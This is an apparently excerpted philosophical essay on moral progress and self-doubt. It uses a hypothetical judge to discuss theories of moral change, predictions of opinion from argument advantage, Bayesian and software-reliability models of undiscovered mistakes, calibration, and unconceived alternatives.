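Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, thinks we can recognize moral progress without imagining a perfect morality, just as we can know that one knife cuts better than another without imagining a perfect knife. He regards morality as a social technology for remedying "altruism failures", in which people fail to respond to one another's needs and wishes, and thinks it progresses when it remedies them better. Amanda Roth similarly asks whether the problem people started with has shrunk or disappeared, and whether they have fewer problems overall.

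Klenk and Sauer object that there would be no altruism failures left if everyone died. Kitcher would certainly reject that solution, but to explain why, he would have to appeal to something like the value of human life. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell object, more realistically, that we care how people overcome altruism failures. A court could reduce feuds between families by hanging everyone either side accused. To call this a bad solution, we need some view of what people deserve. Kitcher's account therefore depends on part of the standard, though perhaps a fairly small part.

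Buchanan and Powell's own account is pluralist, because it recognises several kinds of progress without reducing them to a single measure. It is also provisional, because they expect people to revise it. Sauer and colleagues describe these kinds:

- **A wider moral circle:** people come to see that someone's race or sex is no reason to give them less consideration.
- **Proper moralisation:** people come to condemn something they wrongly thought harmless, such as sexism at work.
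- **Proper demoralisation:** people stop condemning something harmless, such as marriage between people of different races.
- **Better concepts:** a term such as "sexual harassment" lets people recognise and explain an injustice that they previously had no name for.
- **Better motivation:** people follow moral norms of their own accord, so there is less need to punish them.

Buchanan and Powell count an improvement as moral progress only if it comes at least partly from people using their moral capacities. If a tyrant dies of cancer, his country is better off but has made no moral progress. Similarly, if Parliament shortens prison terms to save money, a judge's sentences may improve even though she judges no better than before.

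People can disagree about which demoralisations are "proper". Lending money at interest is another of the survey's examples, and someone who still thinks it is wrong will regard its acceptance as moral decay. Buchanan and Powell start with changes that most people would call progress and then ask how they happened. Critics reply that this takes the status quo for granted and may reinforce Eurocentric ideas. Chisholm's particularist faces the same objection. Buchanan and Powell can answer that they are willing to revise their examples. Their account supports the judge's belief that some past changes were improvements, but it cannot persuade someone who disputes all the examples.

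### Obligations under beliefs that may change

If the judge's moral beliefs are only the latest in a long series, she may wonder why she should act on them. Stokes (2017), in *Towards a new epistemology of moral progress*, sets four requirements for a theory of moral progress:

1. It must allow us to judge that progress has occurred.
2. It must avoid picturing progress as an ever closer match to timeless moral facts.
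3. It must allow for our beliefs to change again.
4. It must not be "disobligating", meaning that our present moral beliefs must still bind us.

A moral realist will reject the second requirement, because it rules out his own view of progress. But nearly everyone needs the third and fourth, and it is difficult to satisfy both. Suppose a minister asks the judge to jail an innocent man, and the judge replies that this would be wrong. She also accepts that later generations may revise any of her moral beliefs. If accepting this changed the meaning of "it would be wrong" to "people currently disapprove of it", she would have a much weaker reason to refuse.

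Stokes argues that the American philosopher Richard Rorty meets the first three requirements but not the fourth. Rorty thought that moral progress consists in sympathising with more kinds of people, not in discovering existing moral facts. He can therefore call the end of slavery progress and expect further changes. But Stokes thinks that on this account moral beliefs lose their categorical force, which is their power to bind people regardless of what those people want.

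Stokes prefers the view of K. E. Løgstrup, a Danish philosopher who held that when another person's welfare depends on us, we face an "ethical demand" to act for that person's sake. The demand never changes, but changing social norms shape the form it takes. The judge can therefore revise her views about punishment and still owe something to the people in her courtroom. Løgstrup's view less clearly satisfies the second requirement, since an unchanging demand looks rather like a timeless moral fact. The demand also does not determine how long a burglar should spend in prison.

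The judge can satisfy much of the fourth requirement without drawing on Løgstrup. If she expects later judges to condemn some of her sentences but has no idea whether they will find them too long or too short, her expectation gives her no reason to lengthen or shorten them. Similarly, a doctor who is sure that better drugs will exist in fifty years still has to prescribe the best drug she knows of now.

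### A random walk or an arc

Schwitzgebel proposes a way to look for progress in the pattern of moral change. He imagines that a culture's values vary along 26 parameters, labelled A to Z, each from −1 to +1. One society might value racial equality at +0.8, while another values it at −0.3 because its members think they ought to favour their own race. A society might value sexual purity at +0.4, or at 0 if it treats sexual purity as a matter of taste.

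He then compares two theories. According to the Random Walk Theory, values shift at random and there is no real moral progress. According to the Arc of History Theory, they tend to improve, though slowly and with setbacks. The theories make different predictions:

| | Random walk | Arc of history |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic values | No value is hard to leave | Societies near the correct value stay there, or stray only for a while |
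| Directional trends | Trends are temporary and run in different directions in different societies | Societies far from the correct value tend to move towards it |

For example, if the correct value of A is +0.8, a society that starts at −0.6 might move to −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and then +0.2.

To run this test, researchers would need to know the moral values of many different cultures over centuries or, ideally, millennia. Schwitzgebel admits that this would be difficult to do well. One difficulty is that societies conquer, convert and imitate one another, so their values don't change independently. If values change at random, five independent societies will all move in the same direction on any one parameter with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16. They would then agree by chance on one or two of the 26 parameters. Ten independent societies would probably agree on none. But if those ten had so much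 contact that they were only as independent as two separate societies, they would agree by chance on about thirteen. The most useful societies are therefore those that had little contact with others, and many of them left no written records. Where records exist, they mostly give the opinions of the minority who could write.

The limits of the scale cause another problem. A society at +1 can only move down and one at −1 can only move up, so random changes will look like a pull towards the middle. Evidence that societies gather around +0.8 would therefore be more persuasive than evidence that they gather around 0.

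If researchers overcame these difficulties and found both magnetic values and directional trends, they would have shown that values do not change at random, but not that they change for the better. As people become richer, they tend to eat more sugar, and nobody takes this as evidence that sugar is good for them. If one empire conquered the world and taught everyone its values, those values would look magnetic in the data, whatever they were. Someone who valued cruelty would see progress if the world were becoming more cruel. The absence of a trend would not prove that there is no correct standard either, since people might be bad at finding it.

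Schwitzgebel hopes that moral change follows something like an arc, but he worries that people would have the same hope if it were a random walk. We can infer progress from a trend in values only if the correctness of those values helps explain the trend.

### The spread of liberal values

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, offers such an explanation. He is a moral realist who thinks that humanity is becoming more liberal because liberalism is correct. By liberalism he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals and opposing needless coercion and violence, so almost every ethicist today counts as a liberal. His evidence includes these changes:

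- Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.
- Medieval governments executed people for offences such as stealing cabbages and answering back to their parents. They also tortured suspects, a practice that most of the world has since abolished.
- No country was a genuine democracy by modern standards in 1800, whereas about half of all countries are now.
- Many societies accepted slavery throughout history, but over the past few centuries every country has made it illegal.

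Huemer denies that moral change is a random walk, because the changes fit a single coherent outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. Genetic evolution is too slow to explain them. The United States abolished its segregation laws in the 1960s, and there is no reason to think that racists had begun to have fewer children. He also finds it unsatisfying to explain each change separately. Lincoln freed slaves partly to help the Union win the Civil War, but this does not explain why other countries abolished slavery. If slavery ended because it suited farming better than industry, it would be a coincidence that women's suffrage, democracy and opposition to torture spread in the same period.

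In Huemer's explanation, people have some ability to recognise moral truths, but emotion, self-interest and culture also strongly bias them. A few people in any society are slightly less biased than the rest, so they recognise some moral truths that others miss, though not all of them. John Locke, for instance, argued for tolerating people of other religions but not atheists. Huemer thinks that such reformers also tend to be intelligent and reflective, which makes them more likely to become writers, professors or leaders whom others listen to. Once people accept their reforms, the next generation can go further, as later reformers did by extending toleration to atheists.

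This process could produce the magnets and trends that Schwitzgebel describes, even if everyone is biased. It also shows how a moral fact could help explain a historical event without exerting any force on events. If people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they believe is seriously unjust, then the injustice of slavery makes its abolition predictable.

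The weak point is the assumption that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, which is what the sceptic doubts. Huemer supports it by comparing ethics with science, where societies also began with many conflicting errors and are gradually converging. But moral reformers have nothing comparable to the rocks that scientists can use to test a theory about the age of the Earth.

Other philosophers explain the same trend without moral facts. According to Sauer and colleagues, Nathan Cofnas and Jeroen Hopster argue that liberal values spread because people like the safety and protection they offer, and because liberal societies cooperate better and grow richer. Buchanan and Powell suggest that violence fell largely because states became better at keeping the peace. If these explanations are right, liberal values would have spread whether or not they were correct. This doesn't show that the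 values are mistaken, since people might have good reasons to want safety.

Huemer does not treat every long trend as progress. In a later article, *Debunking Leftward Progress*, he denied that his argument supports the growth of redistribution and government regulation. He may be right to treat the two trends differently, but their length and direction alone cannot justify doing so.

Even if we accept Huemer's whole argument, it gives the judge limited reason for confidence. He claims that our practices are reliably better than past ones and that we know some things we should not do, such as keeping slaves, but not that we know exactly how we ought to act. He expects future generations to improve on us.

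### Which opinions gain ground

Researchers have tried to predict moral change without assuming that any opinion is correct. According to their moral argument theory, nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade only conservatives. On any issue, the opinion that is easier to defend with the widely accepted arguments has an "argument advantage" and should gain support.

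Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* gives the example of same-sex marriage. Supporters appeal to fairness and opponents appeal to authority and purity, and opinion has moved quickly in favour of it. Opinion moves more slowly on euthanasia and banning pornography because there are powerful arguments on both sides.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, describe a mathematical model of this process. To see how it works, imagine 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and suppose that half of each group holds the opinion with the advantage. Each year one person in ten hears someone argue for their own opinion. If the opinions differ, the argument succeeds 40% of the time, except that liberals are only half as likely to abandon the advantaged opinion as to adopt it. In the first year:

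| | Adopt the advantaged opinion | Abandon it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Conservatives | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the second year, slightly more people hold the advantaged opinion, so conservatives hear it defended more often and begin to adopt it too. In the model, support among conservatives grows in each round by d × s × q × (l − c), where d is the chance of hearing an argument, s is the chance that an opposing argument succeeds, q is the share of liberals in the population, and l and c are the levels of support among liberals and conservatives. Conservatives therefore follow liberals, and do so faster when there are more liberals.

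Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, tested the theory on American polls. They asked people which general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", support each side of an issue, and gave each opinion a score for argument advantage between −1 and 1. They then used these scores and polling data up to 2010 to predict opinion in 2018 on 63 issues. By their formula, an opinion with 50% support and a score of 0.1 in 2010 should have had about 57% support in 2018. They compared this method with two simpler ones:

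| Prediction for 2018, made from 2010 data | Mean squared error | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| From argument advantage | 19.9 | 4.5 |
| Past trends continue | 27.8 | 5.3 |
| Nothing changes | 44.9 | 6.7 |

For predictions made from 2016 data, argument advantage was no better than past trends. The researchers also already knew what people thought in 2018, so they published forecasts for 2020 before that year's data came out. According to the finished paper, as quoted on the blog Ethical Psychology, the forecasts got the direction of change right in two-thirds of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. Leaving out issues related to singular events raised the share to three-quarters.

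The 2025 study by Strimling and colleagues extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies, using surveys that began in the 1980s. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty again predicted how opinion moved, and more strongly in societies that rely more on them. The global pattern is more reliable than the estimates for individual societies, which are very uncertain because some societies had only two surveys on an issue.

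The evidence that arguments cause these changes is weaker. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on moral persuasion have had mixed results. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments about nine issues and found at least some support for the theory's assumptions about who responds to which arguments. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who often discuss politics are more likely to hold liberal opinions on moral issues, but found little such link among conservatives. This fits the theory, but people with firm opinions may simply talk about politics more.

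These studies are good evidence of directional trends, at least over a few decades and among societies in close contact. They also weaken Huemer's case, because they offer a single explanation, without appeal to moral truth, for changes on many issues in many countries. If everyone responded to arguments about purity and only some people responded to arguments about harm, the model's equations would stay the same, but opinions that people defend by appealing to purity would spread around the world.

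A realist and a debunker can both accept all the polling data and still disagree about why arguments about harm and fairness persuade almost everyone. The realist can reply that they do so because harm and fairness really matter, while the debunker will say that people respond to such arguments because doing so helped their ancestors cooperate.

The judge could still use the theory to guess which of her practices later judges will reject. If she adds a month to a sentence when the offender is rude to her, and can defend this only by appealing to respect for authority, opinion will probably turn against the practice. She should therefore be less confident that nobody will ever call it an error, though a change in opinion wouldn't settle whether it is one.

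### Whether people control their judgements well enough

Klenk and Sauer doubt that people are capable of the moral progress that most theories describe. They argue that both theories that measure progress towards an end point and problem-solving theories like Kitcher's require people to make moral judgements without being influenced by irrelevant features of a situation. Such features influence people's judgements all the time, and people probably cannot prevent this. Full moral progress, by which they mean improvement in both beliefs and behaviour, is therefore unlikely.

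Their evidence comes from Klenk's review of 53 articles on trolley cases and similar dilemmas. The experiments had 11,575 participants and tested 36 features of the situation, including stress, time limits, the order of the cases and whether people read them in a foreign language. The effects were small to medium.

Klenk and Sauer can conclude, without knowing which moral theory is correct, that some of these features mislead people. Some make people more willing to sacrifice one person to save five, as utilitarians recommend, and others make them less willing. The features that make people less willing mislead them if utilitarianism is correct, and the features that make them more willing mislead them if the correct theory forbids the sacrifice.

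Klenk and Sauer also doubt that training will solve the problem. To use a debiasing technique, a person has to notice that she needs it and apply it properly at the right moment, which requires the kind of control she lacks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments on the order of cases showed that moral philosophers are no exception. But Klenk and Sauer accept that they cannot tell how well laboratory results carry over to ordinary life, and that moral progress remains possible in principle.

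*On the Relation between Epistemic Progress and Moral Progress* (Liberti, 2025) examines how far moral progress depends on better judgement. If it depended only on better judgement, people could make some progress by managing bad intellectual habits such as gullibility. But they would not fully control these habits, so they would still make mistakes. Liberti finds it more promising to say that moral progress requires both better judgement and the motivation to act on it.

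She also considers the philosopher Iris Murdoch. On Liberti's reading, Murdoch thinks that people come to see situations more accurately by becoming morally better, in particular less self-absorbed, rather than the other way round. If so, the judge can improve without first controlling every influence on her judgement. But she cannot use this to check whether she has improved, because she would first have to know that she has become a better person.

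A simpler reply is that a society can make progress even if none of its members fully controls their judgements. Strimling and colleagues point out that influences on individuals may have little effect on a whole population unless they push opinion in one direction. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a moral question, and each has an independent 52% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 90% of the time. Moods and stress vary from person to person, so many of the errors they cause should cancel out.

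Pooling people's judgments works only if they are right more often than not and do not share the same errors. If each of about 1,000 independent voters has a 48% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time. English judges in 1800 supported hanging because of a shared view rather than passing moods, so asking more of them would not have helped. The features that Klenk and Sauer discuss are therefore probably a smaller threat to a society's moral progress than prejudices that nearly everyone shares.

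Institutions can also make self-control less important. Sauer and colleagues cite Sauer's suggestion that societies can design institutions to work around the limits of human moral psychology. Markets, for example, get selfish people to cooperate with strangers. Once a court knows that victims' fame influences the judge, a clerk could remove the victims' names from her files so that she would not have to try to ignore their fame.

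The judge benefits less from this than her society does. She passes sentence alone, so nobody else's errors cancel out hers, and she will not live through the centuries that Huemer's reformers need. She could ask a colleague to sentence a sample of her cases without seeing her decisions. Differences between their sentences would point to errors that only one of them makes.

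## How confidence should change as mistakes are found and corrected

Suppose the colleague sentences a sample of the judge's cases, they compare results, and the judge corrects four mistakes. She has a reason to be more confident, because her practice now has four fewer mistakes. But she has also learned that she made at least four, and whatever led her to make them may have led her to make others, which is a reason to be less confident. Williams's figure of 46% described someone's confidence at a single moment, but she needs to know how hers should change.

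### A model of hidden mistakes

A hypothetical model shows how the two reasons combine. In it, the judge's practice contains an unknown number of mistakes, such as punishing burglars more for robbing famous people. If she knew the average number of mistakes, m, for judges like her, her own number would follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent, fairly rare events occur. The chance that she makes no mistakes would then be e^(−m), which is 37% if m is 1 and 2% if m is 4.

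She doesn't know the average, so she spreads her confidence over the possible values. The model uses a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 1, which peaks at 1, has a mean of 2 and tails off slowly. Each review has a one-half chance of catching each remaining mistake, and she fixes whatever she catches.

These assumptions give her a 25% chance of having no mistakes at the start. After n reviews that have found k mistakes in total, the chance that none remain is (1 − 1/2^(n+1))^(k+2). For a single review, this gives:

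| Mistakes found and fixed | Chance that none remain | Expected number remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 42% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 32% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 24% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 18% | 2.0 |

The judge should be more confident than before if she finds two mistakes or fewer, and less confident if she finds three or more, even though she has fixed all the ones she found. After fixing four, she should expect two more, the same number she expected before she began, because she now thinks a judge like her makes about four mistakes rather than about two.

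None of this is a reason to avoid reviews. Before the first review, she should expect her confidence to rise from 25% to 44% on average, and finding mistakes lets her correct them even if her confidence falls.

If she finds four mistakes and then finds none in three more reviews, her confidence rises from 18% to 45%, then 68%, then 83%. She would need two more clean reviews to pass 95%.

Suppose she may also have blind spots that no review can catch, and that their number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5. The chance that she has none is e^(−0.5), or 61%, and this figure never changes because reviews give her no information about them. Her confidence that no mistakes remain therefore falls from 83% to 50%, and no number of clean reviews can raise it above 61%.

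### When a discovery carries no news

The fall to 18% depends on her being unsure how good a judge she is. If she knew that judges like her make two mistakes on average, her confidence would start at 14% and rise to 37% after one review, whether the review found no mistakes or ten.

Software engineers face the same problem when they test a program in several rounds, or reviews, and want to know whether any faults remain. In *Reliability estimation for a software system with sequential independent reviews*, Rallis and Lansdowne (2001) compared the probability that all the faults have been found, calculated before seeing how many each review found, with the same probability calculated afterwards. Vasanthi and Arulmozhi (2013) extended this to several types of fault in *Software reliability estimation using Bayesian approach*. They found that, with a Poisson distribution whose mean is known,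 confidence depends on the number and quality of the reviews but not on the number of faults. They call this remarkable because it makes the result of a statistical analysis independent of all the data.

A judge who says "I always knew I made a few mistakes, and now I've fixed four of them" is reasoning as if she knew how many mistakes she makes on average. If she knew the exact number, each discovery would even make her more confident. For example, if a clerk told her that he had altered exactly five files as a test, each one she found would leave one fewer to find.

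### The catch rate is an assumption about the standard

The model also assumes that each review catches half of the remaining mistakes, and a great deal depends on this. Here is the same record, four mistakes followed by three clean reviews, with other assumptions and no blind spots:

| Share of remaining mistakes that each review catches | Chance that none remain |
|---|---|
| 80% | More than 99% |
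| 50% | 83% |
| 90% of the obvious half, 10% of the subtle half | 34% |
| 20% | 25% |

At a catch rate of 20%, she ends up no more confident than she was before the first review. She should worry more about having a mixture of obvious and subtle mistakes, because that possibility fits her record well. She would be over twice as likely to find four mistakes and then nothing if half of her mistakes were subtle than if all of them were equally easy to catch. Several clean reviews in a row may only mean that no obvious mistakes are left.

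She could try to measure the catch rate. If her clerk secretly doubled the sentence in twenty old files and she noticed ten of them, she would have caught half. But the clerk can only plant mistakes that he recognises as mistakes, and she may be much worse at catching the kinds that neither of them recognises.

Another method needs two people. Cook explains how software testers can use the Lincoln index, a simple statistic, to estimate how many bugs a program contains. Suppose the judge finds 20 mistaken sentences in a set of files, her colleague finds 15 in the same set, and 5 are on both lists. He found a quarter of her 20, so his 15 are presumably about a quarter of all the mistakes, which would make the total about 60. Together they have found 30, so about 30 are left.

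The calculation requires the two judges to miss mistakes independently. If both find the obvious ones and overlook the subtle ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If they both wrongly believe that burglars belong in prison, the mistakes that follow from this belief will be on neither list and will not affect the estimate.

A catch rate is partly an assumption about the standard. When the judge says that a review catches half of her mistakes, she is making a claim about which of her sentences are mistakes, including ones she has never noticed. If no burglar should go to prison, her reviews have missed hundreds of mistakes. She may also have "fixed" some sentences that were already correct, if a victim's fame does matter after all.

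### What happened when engineers used such models

*Methods and problems of software reliability estimation* (Karanta, 2006) surveys dozens of models that engineers use to decide when to stop testing a program and release it. In a well-known model by Goel and Okumoto, the expected number of failures by time t is N(1 − e^(−bt)), where N is the total number expected eventually and b is the rate of discovery. In this model, failures come quickly at first and then more slowly, and an engineer can fit the curve to past failures to estimate how many remain.

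According to Karanta, most of the models assume that people use the program in the same way throughout, that faults of the same severity are equally easy to come across, and that programmers fix each fault at once without creating new ones. The last assumption has attracted the most criticism. The judge's model also assumes that corrections introduce no new mistakes. If each of her four corrections had a 10% chance of introducing one, her confidence after the first review would be 12% instead of 18%.

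*A sequential Bayesian generalization of the Jelinski–Moranda software reliability model* (2006) starts from the same kind of distribution for the number of faults as the judge's model, since a Poisson distribution with a gamma-distributed mean is a negative binomial. According to *A Bayesian modification to the Jelinski-Moranda software reliability growth model*, the original model's predictions are often grossly inaccurate, and both the original and a Bayesian version tend to be too optimistic, probably because they share an implausible assumption. The Jelinski–Moranda model treats all faults as equally easy to trigger, the same assumption that turned 34% into 83% in the judge's case.

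Engineers discovered that the models were too optimistic because programs kept failing after the models had predicted they would run. The judge has no comparable way to discover this about her own model.

Even a perfect test record supports only limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, responded to a requirement that some aircraft equipment fail less than once in a billion hours. Equipment that failed once in a billion hours on average would still have a 5% chance of running for three billion hours without a failure. Engineers would therefore need three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years, to rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence.

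By the same arithmetic, if the judge reviewed three hundred sentences and found no mistakes, she could be 95% confident only that her error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were just under 1%, she would still make nearly three mistakes, on average, in her next three hundred sentences.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the problem almost twenty years later. Faster computers had made it possible to run far more tests, so engineers had more reason to worry about whether they could trust the "test oracle", which decides whether a program's output is correct. They also complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. The judge is her own test oracle, so she can't find out whether she recognises a deserved sentence by rereading more files.

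*STADS* (2018) borrows a different method from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. A common rule estimates the chance that the next animal caught will be a new species as the share of animals caught so far that are the only ones of their species. If the judge has found fifty mistakes and five of them are the only ones of their kind, there is about a 10% chance that the next mistake she finds will be of a new kind. She doesn't have to list the missing kinds in advance, but the estimate doesn't cover kinds of mistake that her way of searching can't find.

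### Settling on the truth without a signal

Perhaps the judge could hope to get everything right eventually, even if she can't tell when she has. Formal learning theory studies this possibility mathematically. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold founded the field in the 1960s, and Kevin Kelly and others later developed it into a theory of scientific method.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all ravens are black. She could follow a bold rule and believe that they are all black after seeing one black raven, changing her mind only if she sees one of another colour. Or she could follow a sceptical rule and give no answer unless she sees a raven that isn't black.

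The bold rule gives the right answer from the first bird on if all the ravens are black, and otherwise from the moment the ornithologist sees a white one. The sceptic never answers the question if all the ravens are black. But the bold ornithologist can never announce that the inquiry is over, because the next raven might be white. Learning theorists call this convergence in the limit, which means eventually settling on the right answer without ever being able to tell that one has.

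The judge could follow a similar rule. Whenever she has fixed all the mistakes she knows of, she says that none remain, and she takes it back when she finds another. If she has a finite number of mistakes, would eventually find each one, and makes no new ones, she will eventually say that none remain and be right from then on. This is a good reason to keep looking, but it doesn't justify believing what she says today.

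According to the encyclopedia entry, even if some ravens stay hidden forever, "all ravens are black" would at least fit everything the ornithologist observes. That may be good enough in ornithology, but a man imprisoned for a crime that never deserved prison is no better off if the judge never notices her mistake.

There is a further problem if she wants to know whether she will ever stop making mistakes. Imagine that she goes on sentencing forever and finds out at once whether each sentence was right. She wants a rule that settles on "yes" if her mistakes eventually stop and on "no" if they never do. No rule can guarantee this, as a short argument shows:

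1. Suppose she passes one correct sentence after another. The rule must say "yes" at some point, because if she never made another mistake, "yes" would be the right answer.
2. Now suppose that she makes a mistake just after the rule says "yes", and then goes back to passing correct sentences. By the same reasoning, the rule must say "yes" again at some point.
3. If she makes another mistake each time this happens, her mistakes never stop. But the rule keeps returning to "yes", so it never settles on "no".

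Even this imaginary judge, who always learns whether she was right, has no rule guaranteed to determine whether she will ever stop making mistakes.

Kelly and Glymour, in *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth* (online 2022), distinguish two ways of converging to the truth. In the more demanding one, the inquirer eventually reaches the complete truth and keeps it. In the other, she eventually settles on the right answer to each question, but she may never have the right answers to all of them at once. The judge, for example, might correct one mistake and make a new one every year, because new kinds of cases keep coming before her. She would eventually correct every mistake she made, but her practice would never be free of mistakes.

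### Knowing and knowing that one knows

James draws the same distinction in his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*. He divides people who believe that we can find the truth into two groups. Absolutists think we can also know when we have found it, while empiricists think we can find it without ever knowing infallibly that we have. James sides with the empiricists, but he admits that we are all absolutists by instinct. When we feel certain, something seems to click inside us. He recommends treating this instinct as a weakness, since philosophers have sincerely questioned almost everything that other philosophers called certain.

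James's point is mainly about certainty. It leaves open whether someone who knows something must at least know that she knows it. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that she need not. His example is a man who estimates the height of a distant tree, but the argument also works for prison sentences.

Suppose a burglar deserves exactly 18 months. The judge knows that she cannot measure what people deserve to the nearest month, and that whatever term he deserved, she would not know that he doesn't deserve one month more. She certainly knows that he does not deserve 120 months. If knowing something implied knowing that one knows it, she would also know that she knows this. She would not know it if he deserved 119 months, so she could infer that he doesn't deserve 119 either. She would then know that too, and could rule out 118 in the same way. After 102 such steps,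 she would "know" that he does not deserve 18 months, which is false.

Nobody can know something false, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. Williamson gives up the principle that knowing implies knowing that one knows. Others keep it and deny that knowledge always needs a margin for error. But the margin seems hard to avoid for someone whose judgement is as imprecise as the judge's.

If Williamson is right, each further layer of knowledge requires a wider margin for error. At best, she knows that the burglar doesn't deserve 20 months or more, but she knows that she knows this only about terms of 21 months or more. She cannot know that the 18 months she gave him are exactly right, because for all she knows he deserves 19. She could pass three hundred perfect sentences and know that none is far wrong without knowing that they are perfect.

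### Correcting confidence from a track record

The agent might do better to give up on certainty and try to match her confidence to how often she is right. Roush's *Second guessing* (2009) sets out a general rule for this, and her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, explains it further. The rule uses a calibration curve, which gives the probability that the agent is right at each level of confidence.

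Suppose the judge has often predicted whether an offender would commit another crime within two years. In 200 cases she was 90% sure that the offender wouldn't, and 140 of those offenders didn't, so she was right only 70% of the time. Under Roush's rule, the next time she is 90% sure of such a prediction, she should lower her confidence to 70%.

The correction can also raise her confidence. If she was right 75% of the time when she felt 60% sure, she should raise her confidence to 75%. The size of the correction may differ from one level of confidence to another, so she can't subtract 20 points from everything. If she has little evidence about her calibration, she should correct her confidence by less. Roush notes that nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of their own calibration curve.

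Other philosophers have proposed different rules. Suppose Anton and Ana reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence because Anton interprets it correctly and Ana misreads it. They then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time. On one proposal, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, which seems unfair to Anton, who reasoned well. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz suggest instead that both should be 60% confident in the conclusion that the evidence really supports. Roush objects that Ana can't follow this advice, because she doesn't know that she misread the evidence. Ana can follow Roush's own rule, because it starts from the confidence each person actually has. The same objection matters for an agent whose standard is underspecified, because she can't start from what it really requires.

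### Why moral judgements have no scoreboard

Roush's rule works for predictions about reoffending because the judge can wait two years and see whether they were right. Researchers also compared forecasts with outcomes to show that training improves forecasting. But the judge can't find out by waiting whether a burglar deserved eighteen months in prison. Whether he commits another crime after his release doesn't settle what he deserved for the first one.

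The judge could try to score herself by rereading her old files. Suppose she finds a hundred sentences that she was 90% sure of and still agrees with 97 of them. This doesn't show that she is right 97% of the time, because she used her own judgement to check itself. The *Epistemic Self-Doubt* entry describes a doctor who does the same. He has evidence that he is unreliable, so he reviews his past decisions, counts each one he feels confident about as correct, and concludes that he is reliable after all. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The judge could get the same score even if all her sentences were far too long.

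The three sentences she changed her mind about are more informative, because in each case either her old verdict or her new one is wrong. To conclude that the old verdict was wrong every time, she would have to assume that her judgement has improved.

A record of changed judgements can also help her predict future changes. If judgements that she is 90% sure of survive ten years of further thought only 70% of the time, she should be about 70% confident that a judgement she is now 90% sure of will survive the next ten. She can treat that figure as an estimate of whether the judgement is right only if further thought tends to correct mistakes.

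Relying on someone with better judgement would raise the same difficulty. Philosophers call this the credentials problem, following Michael Cholbi. A moral expert doesn't need another expert's advice, and a person who needs advice doesn't know enough to tell whether it is correct. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) argues that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, an agent would need some idea of which theory that is to be sure that someone is an expert.

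Sarah McGrath makes a related point by comparing ethics with weather forecasting. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can check a forecaster's record by looking out the window, but to check whether a moral adviser has been right, we have to use moral judgement, which is what we wanted help with.

It is still possible to tell good moral judges from bad ones. In the 1780s, when English courts could hang men for having sex with each other, Jeremy Bentham argued that the law should not punish them. Most people today think he was right, and they may reasonably take his other unpopular opinions more seriously because of it. But they are evaluating him by their own standard, and the judges who imposed those death sentences would have counted the same opinion against him.

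The judge could also consider her record in another subject, as Sinhababu suggests. If she is overconfident when predicting who will reoffend, and the same habits of mind affect her sentencing, she could be less sure of her sentences. But she cannot learn from her forecasting record whether those sentences are too long or too short.

### Answers that nobody has thought of

All these methods test the judge's answers against alternatives that somebody has already considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that would have explained their evidence as well as the ones they accepted. Later scientists thought of those theories and adopted them. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

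One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin, who explained heredity by supposing that every part of a parent's body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin seems never to have considered the idea that parents and children resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. When scientists accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals, their reasoning is unreliable if they have missed a serious one.

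The older pessimistic induction is based on theories that turned out to be false, while Stanford's argument is about the people who produce theories. A scientist therefore can't answer Stanford just by pointing out that her theory is better than the discarded ones. She would need some reason to think that she and her colleagues are better than their predecessors at imagining alternatives.

The judge may be in a similar position. Suppose she considers three theories of what sentences should do: reflect what offenders deserve, deter other people, or reform the offender. She gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, which add up to 100% and so leave no room for a theory she hasn't thought of. If she reserves 20% for such theories, the others fall to 48%, 24% and 8%. But she can't use her files to adjust the 20%, because nobody can work out how well an unknown theory fits the files.

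She may also overlook possible actions. An English judge in 1800 might have carefully compared hanging, transportation to a penal colony and whipping, and decided correctly which was least bad. He would not have considered probation, which reformers developed only later in the century.

Stanford's argument is less damaging if a missing theory would make little difference in practice. A new theory of punishment might give a different explanation of why ten years is too long a sentence for stealing a bicycle, but still agree that it is too long. The judge can therefore stay confident in her clearest cases. Stanford's argument is more damaging to the claim that none of her acts is wrong, since a new theory would only have to disagree with her about one kind of case to undermine that claim.

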